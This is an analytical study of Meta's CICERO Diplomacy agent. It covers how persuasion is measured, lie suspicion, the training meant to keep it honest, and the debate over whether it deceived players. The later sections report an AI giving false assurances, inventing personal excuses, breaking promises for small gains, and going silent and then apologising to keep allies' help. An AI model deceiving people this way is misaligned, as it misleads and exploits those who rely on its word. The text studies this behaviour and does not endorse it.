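In their example, England tells Germany that it could take St Petersburg from Russia if it gets into Sweden, and offers to support that move. Germany's initial orders send its fleet in the Skagerrak to the North Sea. If the final orders send the fleet to Sweden instead, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany had already planned to go to Sweden, England gets no credit, even if Germany stuck to the plan only because of the promised support.

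Let *m* be the suggested order, *I* the recipient's initial orders and *F* the recipient's final orders. Then

persuasion = 1 if *m* ∈ *F* and *m* ∉ *I*, and 0 otherwise.

The formula records a change of plan but not its cause. Germany may have switched to Sweden because of something France wrote, or after a second look at the map, and England would still get the credit. Players also knew they still had ten minutes to negotiate, so some probably entered initial orders without much thought. These problems inflate the success rates of both people and CICERO, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone.

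To apply the definition to 27,665 messages, the researchers needed a program that could find suggested orders in ordinary English. They used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that turns a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom. Different wordings of the same idea should produce the same diagram, so "stab", "betray" and "treason" all belong to one concept. The diagram for England's offer must contain a move with Germany's fleet as the unit and Sweden as the destination.

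Diplomacy players leave out much of the information such a diagram needs. England's message names no units, so a reader has to look at the map to see that the fleet in the Skagerrak would move and that an English fleet in Norway would support it. Annotators could therefore see the map, the date and the names of the sender and recipient when they converted 8,878 messages from earlier human games. About half of these messages contained no planned move. Only 598 contained all the necessary information, and the rest left out something, such as where a unit was or what a player was agreeing to.

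The researchers trained a parser on these examples and scored it with SMATCH, which measures how much two AMR diagrams overlap on a scale of 0 to 100. A general-purpose parser scored only 22.8 on Diplomacy messages, and training on the new examples raised this to 61.9. Giving the parser each message's sender and recipient, and replacing pronouns and abbreviations with full names, raised the score to 66.6.

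The parser still made many mistakes, but measuring persuasion only requires it to get the suggested order right. In a check on a sample of messages, 81% of the cases the persuasion detector flagged were real (its precision), and it found 72% of the real cases (its recall).

The parser distorts the success rate more when it finds a suggestion in a message that contains none than when it misses one completely. A false detection adds an attempt that will almost always fail, while a missed suggestion is left out of both the attempts and the successes. If false detections were more common in CICERO's messages than in people's, CICERO's success rate would look too low. Wongkamjan and colleagues report one precision and one recall for all senders, so the size of this effect is unknown.

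### The four success rates

Both people and CICERO tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Applying that percentage to the message counts gives rough numbers of attempts and successes:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Estimated attempts | Success rate | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 180 | 21.1% | 38 |
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 560 | 10.9% | 61 |
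| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 410 | 8.6% | 35 |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 1,070 | 7.0% | 75 |

The main comparison, between how often people and CICERO persuaded human players, therefore depends on about 100 successful attempts. If every attempt were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 15% to 27% for human senders and 8% to 14% for CICERO. The interval for the 10-point gap between them would be about 4 to 17 percentage points.

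Attempts in the same game are not independent, however. One compliant player, or one alliance that lasts for years, can supply several of the successes. The usual correction multiplies the variance of each rate by

1 + (*n* − 1)ρ

where *n* is the number of attempts per game and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts in the same game. On average, each game had about eight attempts between people and 23 from CICERO to people. If ρ is 0.1, the variance of CICERO's rate more than triples, and the interval for the gap widens to about 1 to 19 points. If ρ is 0.2, the interval includes zero. The published results don't give ρ.

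This correction is probably too harsh, because the same people received both kinds of suggestion in the same games. A compliant player would raise both rates and leave the gap much the same. Comparing the rates within each game would account for this, but Wongkamjan and colleagues' published error bars show only how much each rate varied across the 24 games. People were probably more persuasive per attempt, but it is hard to tell by how much.

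The difference in the total number of changed plans was smaller, because CICERO wrote more. It sent each human opponent about 25 messages a game, while people sent one another about 16. By the estimates above, a person persuaded a given human opponent to change an order about once every three or four games, and CICERO did so about once every four or five. According to a footnote in the paper, people made more attempts per game, but the message counts suggest that CICERO did.

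People had almost no advantage over CICERO when the recipient was another copy of CICERO. CICERO gives the conversation little weight when it chooses its own orders. An argument can still change those orders by changing CICERO's prediction of what other players will do, but eloquence makes little difference. The two low rates in the table therefore probably reflect how CICERO handles incoming messages more than anyone's skill at persuasion.

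### How CICERO selects what to suggest

CICERO suggests the set of orders that is best for itself among those it rates as reasonably likely for its partner, but its threshold for "reasonably likely" is low. According to Brown and colleagues, a set qualifies if it is at least a tenth as likely as the partner's most likely set, both in the planner's prediction and in a separate model of what people tend to propose in such a conversation. If no set qualifies, CICERO uses the proposal that a person would be most likely to make.

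Suppose CICERO is playing England and estimates that Germany's fleet has a 50% chance of moving to the North Sea, a 10% chance of moving to Sweden and a 2% chance of moving to Denmark. The cut-off is 5%, which rules out Denmark. If Sweden is better for England than the North Sea, and a human England might plausibly propose it, CICERO will suggest Sweden even though that move is unlikely.

The rule therefore still gives CICERO many chances to change a partner's mind. But CICERO will rarely propose a move that its own planner would not predict, while a persuasive person can sometimes talk an opponent into a move that nobody would have predicted.

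The language model then drafts eight messages. For each one, CICERO predicts what orders the recipient would give if it sent the draft, and calculates how well its own planned orders would do against them. A draft that reveals a coming attack to the victim scores badly, for example, because the victim would probably defend. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.7 percentage points of the final score, or by a factor of 1.1, CICERO discards the worst three and chooses at random among the rest.

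The developers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply only about 15% of the time. When it did apply, it helped somewhat. Experts who preferred one message of a pair chose the one that had passed the filter 62% of the time. But the filter was meant to prevent blunders, and CICERO never deliberately sent the highest-scoring draft. Brown and colleagues chose this cautious approach to avoid restricting the dialogue too much. Most of the time, CICERO had a planned suggestion but did not try to find the most convincing wording for it.

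### Suggestions that a partner had already planned

CICERO's way of choosing suggestions could lower its measured success even if people found its messages perfectly convincing. Let *q* be the share of suggestions that are already in the recipient's initial orders, and *p* the chance that a recipient accepts a suggestion that is new. If every suggestion counts as an attempt, then

success rate = (1 − *q*) × *p*.

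Suppose that people and CICERO are equally persuasive, and that recipients accept a quarter of the suggested moves they hadn't already planned. If recipients had already planned 20% of the moves people suggest and 60% of the moves CICERO suggests, the success rate is 20% for people and 10% for CICERO. These invented figures give almost the same gap that Wongkamjan and colleagues measured.

It isn't clear whether the real figures work this way. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe an attempt only as something a sender initiates and give no formula for it. If they left out suggestions that matched the recipient's initial orders, these could not have lowered anyone's success rate.

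Suggesting a move that a partner has already planned can still be useful. If Germany plans to move to Sweden and England offers support, the move is more likely to succeed, and Germany is less likely to drop it when Russia proposes something else. Requests to do nothing are also hard to measure by this method. Players often agree to keep a province such as Burgundy empty, but the game has no order for staying out of a province.

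### Why people followed CICERO less often

There is good evidence that CICERO was weak at giving reasons. Brown and colleagues write that their language model had little ability to discuss what would happen if a player moved differently, or to explain a complicated set of moves clearly. An intent listed the moves but not the reasons for them. In Lee's article, May says that CICERO struggles to be really convincing and doesn't react much to what other players write. A partner who doubted a suggestion and asked CICERO why it had made it may often have received a poor explanation.

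CICERO could be convincing when the best argument was a concrete move. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a test game in which CICERO, playing France, argued over Tunis with one of the paper's authors, playing Turkey. CICERO suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called these targets impossible, CICERO listed two fleet moves that would open the way to Rome, and Turkey gave in. The developers chose this example to show CICERO at its best, so it gives little idea of how often CICERO persuaded players this way.

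Distrust may explain part of the gap too. The players knew bots were present and suspected CICERO of lying more often than they suspected one another. If this made them ignore good advice, CICERO's success rate should have been lower among players who had labelled it a bot than among those who took it for a person. The researchers could make this comparison because they recorded players' guesses throughout each game. A lower rate would not prove that distrust was the cause, however, because a player might decide that an opponent was a bot after receiving several unconvincing messages from it.

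Some of the distrust may have been a response to CICERO's strong position rather than to its being a bot. CICERO usually held more supply centres than the human players, and a sensible player is wary of helping someone who is ahead.

Overlap with existing plans would be the easiest explanation to check, because the researchers have both the recipients' initial orders and the suggestions the parser extracted. They could calculate what share of the suggestions matched a move the recipient had already planned. If this share was about the same for people and CICERO, overlap can't account for the difference between them.

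They would also need to know how good the suggestions were, since players have reason to reject bad ones. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure for detecting deception that could help. It uses CICERO's value function, the network that estimates each player's final score. The measure subtracts the score a recipient could expect from keeping to their likely plan from the score they could expect from following the proposal. Both estimates assume that the sender keeps any promise made with the proposal. If Germany could expect 21% of the final score by going to Sweden with English support, as proposed, and 18% by going to the North Sea, its likely plan, the proposal is worth 3 percentage points to Germany.

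With this measure, researchers could compare suggestions from people and from CICERO that offered the recipient similar gains. However, CICERO uses the same value function to choose its suggestions, so they might look better by this measure than they were.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing data can narrow down the possibilities, but a new experiment could separate them properly. After players had entered their initial orders, CICERO's planner would produce two suggestions of similar value for a given recipient, one that the recipient had already planned and one that was new. The researchers would then decide three things at random:

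- which of the two suggestions to send
- whether CICERO or a skilled human player writes the message
- whether the recipient learns who wrote it

If CICERO's arguments are the problem, the human-written messages should work better even when recipients don't know who wrote them. If distrust of bots is the problem, CICERO's messages should do worse when recipients know a bot wrote them. If the gap comes from proposals overlapping with recipients' existing plans, people and CICERO should be equally successful at persuading recipients to make new moves. These explanations are compatible, so more than one of these results could appear.

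The researchers could also withhold some messages. This would show whether a suggestion makes players more likely to stick to a move they had already planned, which the present measure does not capture.

Such an experiment would be feasible. It would need about 200 suggestions of new moves in each of the two groups, and more to allow for clustering, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 11% and 21%. The 24 games produced about 740 suggestions to human players, so the experiment would probably need to be somewhat larger.

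### Alliances and plans that last several turns

Much of the persuasion in Diplomacy concerns whom to trust, and comparing single orders largely misses this. Wongkamjan and colleagues also acknowledge that their detector looks back only one message, so it can miss a move that two players settle on after a longer discussion.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) includes an example in which Turkey wants to work with Russia after betraying it. Turkey admits the betrayal, argues that no other power has a reason to offer Russia a fair alliance, and proposes attacks on Warsaw and Moscow. Russia then orders both attacks, and Turkey supports the one on Moscow. In another example, Turkey talks Italy into a truce. Italy's army leaves Bulgaria for Greece, a Turkish army takes its place, and three Italian fleets head west.

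Comparing initial and final orders might detect some of these moves, but it would miss the decision to trust Turkey. Judging persuasion by the orders that follow a conversation can count moves that the conversation didn't cause, since Russia might have attacked Moscow anyway.

CICERO sometimes gave this kind of longer-term advice too. In another of Bakhtin and colleagues' test games, Italy asked CICERO, playing Austria, whether to attack Turkey or go west. CICERO recommended the Lepanto, a well-known plan for an Italian attack on Turkey by sea. Italy agreed but wanted help the following year, and CICERO promised it.

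If Italy then spent two years attacking Turkey, CICERO would have influenced a series of Italian orders but would get little credit for them, because the measure starts afresh every turn. Once Italy had accepted the plan, its initial orders would include the attacks, and any further encouragement from CICERO would count as suggesting something Italy already meant to do. People lose credit in the same way, and probably lose more, because they can deliberately build an alliance over several turns, while CICERO planned its messages only for the current turn.

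## Suspected lies, admitted lies and broken commitments

In the games with a warning, players suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although it seems to have broken fewer promises than they did. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected players' labels of true and false messages. They also used a program to compare the moves players promised with their final orders, and counted a broken commitment whenever a promised move was missing from those orders.

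| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient marked as a lie | Sender admitted a lie | Broken commitment detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 14.4% | not recorded | 0.76% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | not recorded | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | not recorded | not recorded | 0.57% |

In a typical game, a player marked three or four messages from each copy of CICERO as lies, and one message from each human opponent. About once every five games, the program detected a given copy breaking a commitment to a given player. It detected a given human opponent doing so about once every four games.

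### How often players were right

The researchers could check suspicions between people against the senders' own labels. Of the 2,276 messages people sent one another, senders labelled 45 as lies and recipients suspected 162, but only five of the suspected messages were among those 45. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three of the lies, so by this measure players did barely better than chance. A few more suspicions may have been right, because some senders may have labelled their lies as true.

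CICERO didn't label its messages, so its lies can't be checked in this way, but experts reviewed 1,868 messages that people had received in four of the games. Players had marked 289 of these as lies. The experts agreed about five of them and found seven more lies among the 1,579 messages that players had accepted. A marked message was about four times as likely to be a lie as an accepted one, but almost all the suspicions were wrong.

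The gap between 14.4% and 7.1% therefore reflects how much players distrusted CICERO more than how often it lied. Players knew bots were present, and CICERO was usually ahead. One promise broken in the spring could also have led to many perceived lies, if the player then doubted everything CICERO wrote in the fall.

The labels may also have added to the gap. Unlike senders, recipients had no neutral option, so they could not label a message as a mistake when CICERO described an impossible move or contradicted itself. CICERO's filters let some nonsense through, and players may have marked some of it as lies.

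### Lies that people admitted

People admitted that 273 of their messages to CICERO and 45 of their messages to other people were lies. That is 5.3% of the messages they sent to CICERO and 2.0% of those they sent to people, so a message to CICERO was about 2.7 times as likely to be an admitted lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead divide both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. These rates make lying to CICERO look six times as common because they don't account for people sending it more than twice as many messages, which they did because it held most of the seats.

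The corrected figures also suggest that the bots may have made people more honest with one another rather than less honest with CICERO. In a later study of deception, Wongkamjan and colleagues used twelve games without bots in which players had labelled their own messages, and 842 of the 17,289 messages (4.9%) were lies. People lied to CICERO about as often as players in those games had lied to one another, but the rate between people in the games with CICERO was only 2.0%. Two or three people facing four bots have a good reason to stick together. The comparison is rough, because the games differed in format and the later players could count a wider range of messages as lies.

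Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied more to CICERO because they believed it would not hold a grudge. That belief was partly right. CICERO's planner assigned no value to relationships, but its predictions took into account a player's recent orders and messages.

People may also have found it easier to admit lying to a machine. The detected rate of broken commitments was 1.2% for those people made to CICERO and 1.5% for those they made to one another, based on 63 and 35 cases, which is too few for the difference to mean much. If people deceived CICERO much more often than they deceived one another, most of the extra lies must have been about things other than their own moves, or the detection program missed them.

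### What the program could detect

The program used the same parser as the measurement of persuasion, but it was less accurate here. In a sample of 4,792 messages, experts found 28 lies. The program flagged 20 of them (a recall of 0.71) and raised 19 false alarms (a precision of 0.51). So about half of the broken commitments in the table are probably not real.

The comparison may still hold. If the program was equally accurate for every kind of sender, the true rates are about 0.55% for CICERO's messages to people and 1.1% for messages between people, so CICERO still broke half as many commitments per message. If instead false alarms made up the same share of each sender's messages, about 0.4%, CICERO's true rate is about a third of the human rate. The gap could shrink if the parser misread people's messages more often than CICERO's, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report its accuracy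 separately for the two.

Some of the parser's errors came from conditional or brief agreements. In one game, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if another unit dislodged it. The parser treated this as a promise to move to Serbia and recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not. Short replies such as "Sure" sometimes led the parser to invent a move.

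The rates of broken commitments are also measured per message rather than per promise. If CICERO made fewer promises than human players did, it had fewer to break. CICERO and human players tried to persuade at about the same rate, which suggests that their messages were about equally concrete, but the number of promises is not published.

The program could not detect false alliances. In one game, CICERO, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human Italy, who falsely replied that it was open to working together against Austria. No order Italy gave could contradict such a general statement. The program could also miss deals that players agreed over several messages. In another game, Germany agreed with France to keep their border clear, then moved into the Ruhr in the same turn.

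Lies of this kind are common. When Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies from the games without bots by keyword, only 286 contained words for moves, such as "support" or "attack". The sorting was crude, but it suggests that a method based on orders misses most of the lies people tell.

People also broke promises that they had not labelled as lies. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent in four games with CICERO. The senders had admitted to 75 lies, and the experts agreed on only three of them. The experts also found 13 lies that the senders had not admitted. One person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Another, playing England, said they were holding London, marked this as true, and moved the army to Edinburgh. These players may have meant what they wrote and then changed their minds, which is also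 how CICERO's developers explain its broken promises.

The later study by Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to detect lies from the incentives behind a proposal. Besides the recipient's gain if the sender keeps the promise, it estimates two other quantities with CICERO's value function:

- the recipient's loss if they follow the proposal and the sender breaks the promise
- the sender's gain from breaking the promise if the recipient follows the proposal instead of their own plan.

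A classifier combines these estimates with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from the games without bots, including 80 lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the parser could use. Llama 3.1, a general language model, flagged almost half of all messages, and less than 10% of those it flagged were lies.

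The researchers then ran the classifier on Meta's much larger collection of games. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and reviewers who compared the flagged promises with the final orders found that 73% were deceptive. The collection includes messages from both people and CICERO, but the researchers did not report a separate rate for CICERO. They also did not test whether warnings from the classifier would help people during a game.

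### How the developers made CICERO "largely honest"

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They did this mainly through how they labelled its training data. The language model learned to write messages from planned orders, so every human message in the data needed a label showing the orders behind it. Using the players' actual orders as labels fails when a player lies. If England promises to support France into Holland but attacks Belgium instead, a model trained on that example learns to write a friendly promise when the planned orders are an attack.

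The developers therefore trained a second model to infer which orders a message implied, and showed it only turns in which players had probably told the truth. They had no lie labels for these games. Instead, they estimated how likely someone was to complain at the start of the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". According to Brown and colleagues, the lie score of a turn was

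*L* = max over *i*, *j* of Σ *P*(*i* sends *m* to *j* next turn),

where *i* and *j* are any two players and the sum runs over a list of complaints *m*. The developers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

Because the second model had learned mostly from honest players, it would label England's promise with the support order that England never gave. The language model could then learn from the lie as if it were sincere. On a small test set, the labels matched the messages' content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

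During play, the planner supplied only one set of intended orders for CICERO itself, so that it would not discuss one plan and play another. A filter removed draft messages that made those orders look less likely. For example, if CICERO planned to attack Norway, the filter should have removed a draft promising to stay out of Norway.

In a test with an early version of CICERO, 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of the 20 and also removed about a quarter of the other messages. If the league version was similar, slightly under 1% of the messages it sent contradicted its plan. The rate of broken commitments in the later games was about the same, so writing errors alone could explain many of them. The true error rate may have been higher, since expert raters had found 7% of unfiltered messages inconsistent with the plan.

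CICERO was probably most prone to error when it was planning an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a victim the truth about a coming attack, so the language model had few examples of honest messages to learn from in that situation.

CICERO was also not meant to tell opponents everything. In a news report carried by Prasashan, Meta's researchers acknowledged that CICERO could "strategically leave out" information, and Noam Brown, one of its developers, said it would not tell an opponent all the details of an attack. CICERO's value filter removed some drafts that would have warned a victim, while another filter worked against denials of a planned attack. CICERO might therefore send a friendly remark about another part of the board before attacking. Even if every word of the remark was true, the victim could reasonably feel deceived afterward.

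### How CICERO could break a promise it had meant to keep

CICERO planned again after each message, so a sincere promise could soon stop matching its plan. For example, while playing Austria, it might promise Italy support from Serbia and then receive a message from Russia that makes an attack on Austria look likely. CICERO might then do better to use the unit in Serbia for defence.

The planning formula shows how little it takes for CICERO to break such a promise. It chooses the orders *a* that maximise

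*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*),

where *u* is its expected share of the final score and τ is the estimated probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. Suppose a person would keep the promise 90% of the time and choose the defensive orders 1% of the time. Since ln 90 is about 4.5, CICERO will break the promise if doing so is worth more than 0.003 × 4.5, or about 1.4 percentage points of the final score. The average player's share is 14.3%, so CICERO will let an ally down for a fairly small gain.

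CICERO did not have to tell Italy about the change, and in blitz games Russia's message would not have interrupted CICERO's conversation with Italy. A considerate human ally might at least have warned Italy.

Promises about later turns were even weaker, because the planner chose orders only for the current turn. If CICERO promised to help Italy the following year, it was not lying about its plan, because it had not yet planned that year's orders.

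### The dispute over deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of CICERO's games and called it "an expert liar". In their main example, CICERO played France. It discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany, then promised England that it would defend the province if anyone attacked. It then told Germany to go ahead, adding that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO can't have just changed its mind, because it had agreed on the attack with Germany before making the promise to England.

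They describe three other cases. CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression pact with Russia, and when the Russian player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to betray it. In another game, a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

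In 2022, Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers at Meta, wrote that it would never intentionally backstab an ally, though it sometimes changed its mind. On Reddit the same year, MetaAI_Official likewise said that CICERO did not always follow through on what it had discussed, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Both statements came before Park and colleagues published their examples, so neither was a response to the North Sea case.

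*We need to talk about Cicero* applies the developers' explanation to that case. CICERO could have planned the attack when it wrote to Germany, switched to defending England, and switched back before writing to Germany again. The post accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. A person who intends to deceive has a stable, hidden goal, while someone who changes their mind revises the goal in response to something new. The post argues that the practical question is whether CICERO's messages and moves look deceptive and harm another player.

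Park and colleagues' argument from the order of the messages is weaker than it looks. An agreement with Germany did not commit CICERO to anything, because CICERO planned again after every message. The promise to England may also have contradicted the plan without the filter catching it. CICERO's remark that England thought it had French support doesn't prove a plot. The language model could have written it without one, because its input included all of CICERO's conversations, including the promise to England, and it had learned from human players what conspirators write to each other.

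CICERO had no way to plan a false alliance in advance. Its planner chose orders, not a series of messages to different players, and its value filter evaluated only one message at a time. The developers never rewarded the language model for winning, since the self-play training involved no dialogue. CICERO could only have learned deceptive language by imitating people, although Park and colleagues present it as a system that learned to deceive in order to win.

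Still, England received a false assurance that helped its attackers, and the effect on England was the same whether or not CICERO had planned this. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. They also argue that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then upheld. CICERO's developers worked mainly on sincerity. Under the requirement to uphold commitments, an ally that drops a promise for a small gain without saying so is not honest, even if it meant the promise at the time.

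CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend is the clearest falsehood, but it had nothing to do with CICERO's plans. The language model was prone to making up personal details, and tying messages to orders could not prevent this. Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have increased the other player's trust by making CICERO seem human. That is plausible, but they don't show that the message affected the game.

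The transcripts also can't show how often CICERO deceived people. Park and colleagues looked for examples of deception and did not count the promises CICERO kept or compare it with the human players. Their claim that it systematically betrayed its allies needs such a comparison. The later games provide one for promised moves, where CICERO did better than people, but not for alliances and non-aggression pacts, which were central to several of Park and colleagues' examples.

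Sources also disagree about whether deception helped CICERO win. In the report carried by Prasashan, Meta's researchers said that CICERO played worse when it was deceptive and that they had therefore filtered it to be more honest. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that a player who deceives occasionally will do better than one who never does, and treats CICERO's success as evidence that it deceived. This inference is weak because good tactics alone could have produced the same results.

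The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* calls it short-sighted to dismiss deception in a game where lying is allowed, because developers could use capabilities from game-playing systems in other deceptive products. That risk is a reason to study how CICERO misled people, but it doesn't make a promise CICERO broke in Diplomacy worse than the same promise broken by a person.

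A record of CICERO's plans would settle much of the argument about intent. If CICERO planned to defend England when it made the promise, the developers' explanation is right for that message, but if it already planned to help Germany, the promise was false when sent. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged CICERO's intents in the later games, so they may be able to similarly check some of the 53 commitments to people that their program flagged as broken.

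## Order records and simulations of what the talking added

When Meta AI (2022) announced CICERO, it wrote that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". It did not say how often this happened or how it had determined this. In their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues more cautiously called CICERO effective at cooperating with humans. The two conversations they printed as examples, about Tunis and the Lepanto, came from test games against the paper's authors, so they don't show whom the league players preferred.

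League players could have shown a preference for CICERO by writing to it more than to other people, accepting more of its proposals, or supporting its units more often. Meta could have checked all three using the messages and orders from all 40 games. It published a comparison with people only for support orders, and that comparison does not favour CICERO.

### Support orders in the league

A support order can help another unit move into a province (a support move) or help it stay where it is (a support hold). Bakhtin and colleagues counted both kinds whenever one player supported another player's unit. They called a support effective if the turn would have ended differently without it, and a support move coordinated if the supported unit made that move.

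| Average per game | Supports given | Support moves given | Effective supports, given or received | Coordinated support moves, given or received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 6.921 | 4.800 | 1.721 | 3.514 |
| CICERO | 6.875 | 4.075 | 1.475 | 2.600 |
| CICERO's orders before any talk | 5.775 | 3.550 | 1.100 | 2.075 |
| A no-press program's orders | 7.375 | 3.625 | 0.975 | 1.575 |

The orders in the last two rows are hypothetical. For the third row, the researchers ran CICERO's planner at the start of each turn, before the players had exchanged any messages, and recorded the orders it would have given. For the last row, they recorded the orders that would have come from Diplodocus-High, a version of the no-press program Diplodocus, which ignores all messages. They compared both sets of orders with what the other players did in the real games.

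Between the start of a turn and the end, CICERO's coordinated support moves rose from 2.075 to 2.600 a game. The human figure was 3.514, so talking closed

(2.600 − 2.075) / (3.514 − 2.075) = 0.525 / 1.439 ≈ 36%

of the gap between CICERO's first plans and human coordination. In whole numbers, CICERO took part in 104 coordinated support moves over the 40 games, and its first plans would have produced 83. The difference is 21, or about one every two games.

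The same calculation for effective supports gives 60%, so talking looks more useful when only supports that mattered are counted. Bakhtin and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. There were only 21 extra coordinated moves in 40 games, so two or three close alliances could account for a good part of the increase.

### Why the 36% is approximate

The calculation changes only CICERO's orders. It keeps the other players' real orders, which they chose after talking to CICERO, so it can hide some of the effect of talk. Suppose CICERO, playing Austria, plans from the start to move from Vienna to Bohemia, then persuades Italy to support the move. Italy would not have supported it without the conversation. But the "before any talk" row combines Austria's first plan with Italy's real orders, so the pair still counts as coordinated there.

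The error can also go the other way. Austria and Italy might both have had the same Italian attack in mind before they talked, and then agreed on a better one. Austria's first plan would then score nothing because it doesn't match what Italy did, even though the two would have coordinated without talking.

The 36% describes the effect of one more round of talk after many earlier ones. CICERO's order model reads the conversation so far, so its plans at the start of a turn in 1905 presumably reflected four years of messages. The position on the board also reflected those messages.

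Diplodocus-High avoids part of this problem because it reads no messages. With its 1.575 as the baseline, CICERO closed 53% of the gap. But Diplodocus-High also has a different planner and style of play, which may explain some of the difference.

CICERO's rules for starting conversations make it even harder to tell whether talking caused cooperation. It tried to write to a player whenever its first plan for the turn had one of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent. After the first two game years, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns. Because CICERO sought out players it already expected to cooperate with, cooperation after a conversation is weak evidence that the conversation caused it. However, the rule accounted for less than about 16% of CICERO's messages in those later years.

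### Whether people preferred CICERO

The figures allow a rough test of Meta's claim. CICERO had six opponents, so its 2.600 coordinated support moves come to about 0.43 per opponent. If the human average includes support moves coordinated with CICERO, each person coordinated about 3.08 with the five other people, or 0.62 with each, so two people coordinated about 40% more often than a person and CICERO did. If the average excludes those moves, the difference is about 60%.

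CICERO also had more chances to coordinate than most human players. It finished with a higher score than its average opponent and was almost never eliminated early, so it usually had more units and kept them for longer. A comparison per unit would probably make CICERO look worse.

None of this measures preference directly. People may have been willing to work with CICERO but found that it would not commit its units to their plans. Players also cooperate in ways that support orders don't record, for example by agreeing to leave a border empty. Some people no doubt chose CICERO over a human neighbour in some games. But no published figure supports the claim that people in the league generally favoured it, and the closest available figure is evidence against it.

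### Whether help was returned

The published counts can't show whether cooperation was reciprocal, because they add together the support CICERO gave and the support it received. CICERO's count for a game would be three if Italy supported three of CICERO's moves and got nothing in return, if CICERO did all the supporting instead, or if the two took turns.

Support can even set up a betrayal. Markus Zijlstra, the co-author who helped start the league, describes an example in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour. In a no-press game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus entered one of Austria's home centres, then repeatedly gave Zijlstra's units support holds that had no tactical use. Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together and accepted, leaving Austria a little exposed, and Diplodocus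 immediately launched a crippling attack. This habit may also help explain why Diplodocus-High gave more support holds than people did, about 3.8 a game compared with 2.1, yet fewer of its supports were effective.

Zijlstra's account of CICERO is more directly relevant to reciprocity. CICERO's messages had to agree with its plans, so it often stopped writing to a player when it planned to attack them or do something else they would dislike. It sometimes also stopped writing when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for CICERO. At the start of the next turn, it would often apologise and say it would have changed its orders if it had seen the player's message in time. According to Zijlstra, this worked surprisingly well as long as CICERO did not try it repeatedly on the same person. The player often believed it was an honest mistake and kept working with CICERO, which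 had meanwhile improved its position.

Zijlstra thinks CICERO went silent because the filter that checked whether messages were strategically wise rejected every honest draft. If the filter worked as Bakhtin and colleagues describe, it discarded only the worst three of eight drafts, so it can't be the whole explanation. The other filters, or the separate model that decided whether to reply, probably contributed. Zijlstra's guess about the apology is more convincing, because people often write something similar after a silence and the language model learned from people's messages.

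Zijlstra's account is the best evidence that players kept cooperating with CICERO, but the cooperation it describes went mostly one way. The ally gave help, or at least goodwill, and received an excuse in return. A count of broken promises would miss these cases because CICERO had promised nothing. Zijlstra worked on CICERO and gives no numbers, so it is hard to know whether this happened in most games or only in a few memorable ones.

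There are still reasons to expect some reciprocity from CICERO. Its predictions started from what people usually do, and people often return favours. It could therefore predict that an ally would repay help, and lean slightly towards repaying help itself when doing so hardly weakened its own position.

To measure this, researchers could compare how often CICERO supported a player in the turn after that player had supported it with how often it supported the same player at other times. They would need the same figures for human players. They would also have to account for common enemies, since Austria and Italy may support each other for several turns only because both want Turkey's centres. The most informative cases would be those in which returning support meant giving up an advantage.

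Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of the league games, although Bakhtin and colleagues released the data behind their figures and tables. Park and colleagues did not count help given and returned in the transcripts they examined. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* has examples of deals that both sides carried out, but the examples come from games between people.

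### Opponents that reward chatter

Bakhtin and colleagues used simulations to test how CICERO would have done if it had kept quiet, which order records can't show. In the simulations, they could switch off one part of the program at a time. One program played 280 games, 40 with each power, against six copies of either CICERO or an imitation agent. Every game ended in 1908, as in the league. An imitation agent has no planner and chooses its orders, and the plans behind its messages, by predicting what a highly rated human player would do after the same conversation.

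Equal players would score 14.3% each. The developers ran fewer matches against six copies of CICERO because these needed much more computing power.

| The single program | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| CICERO without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
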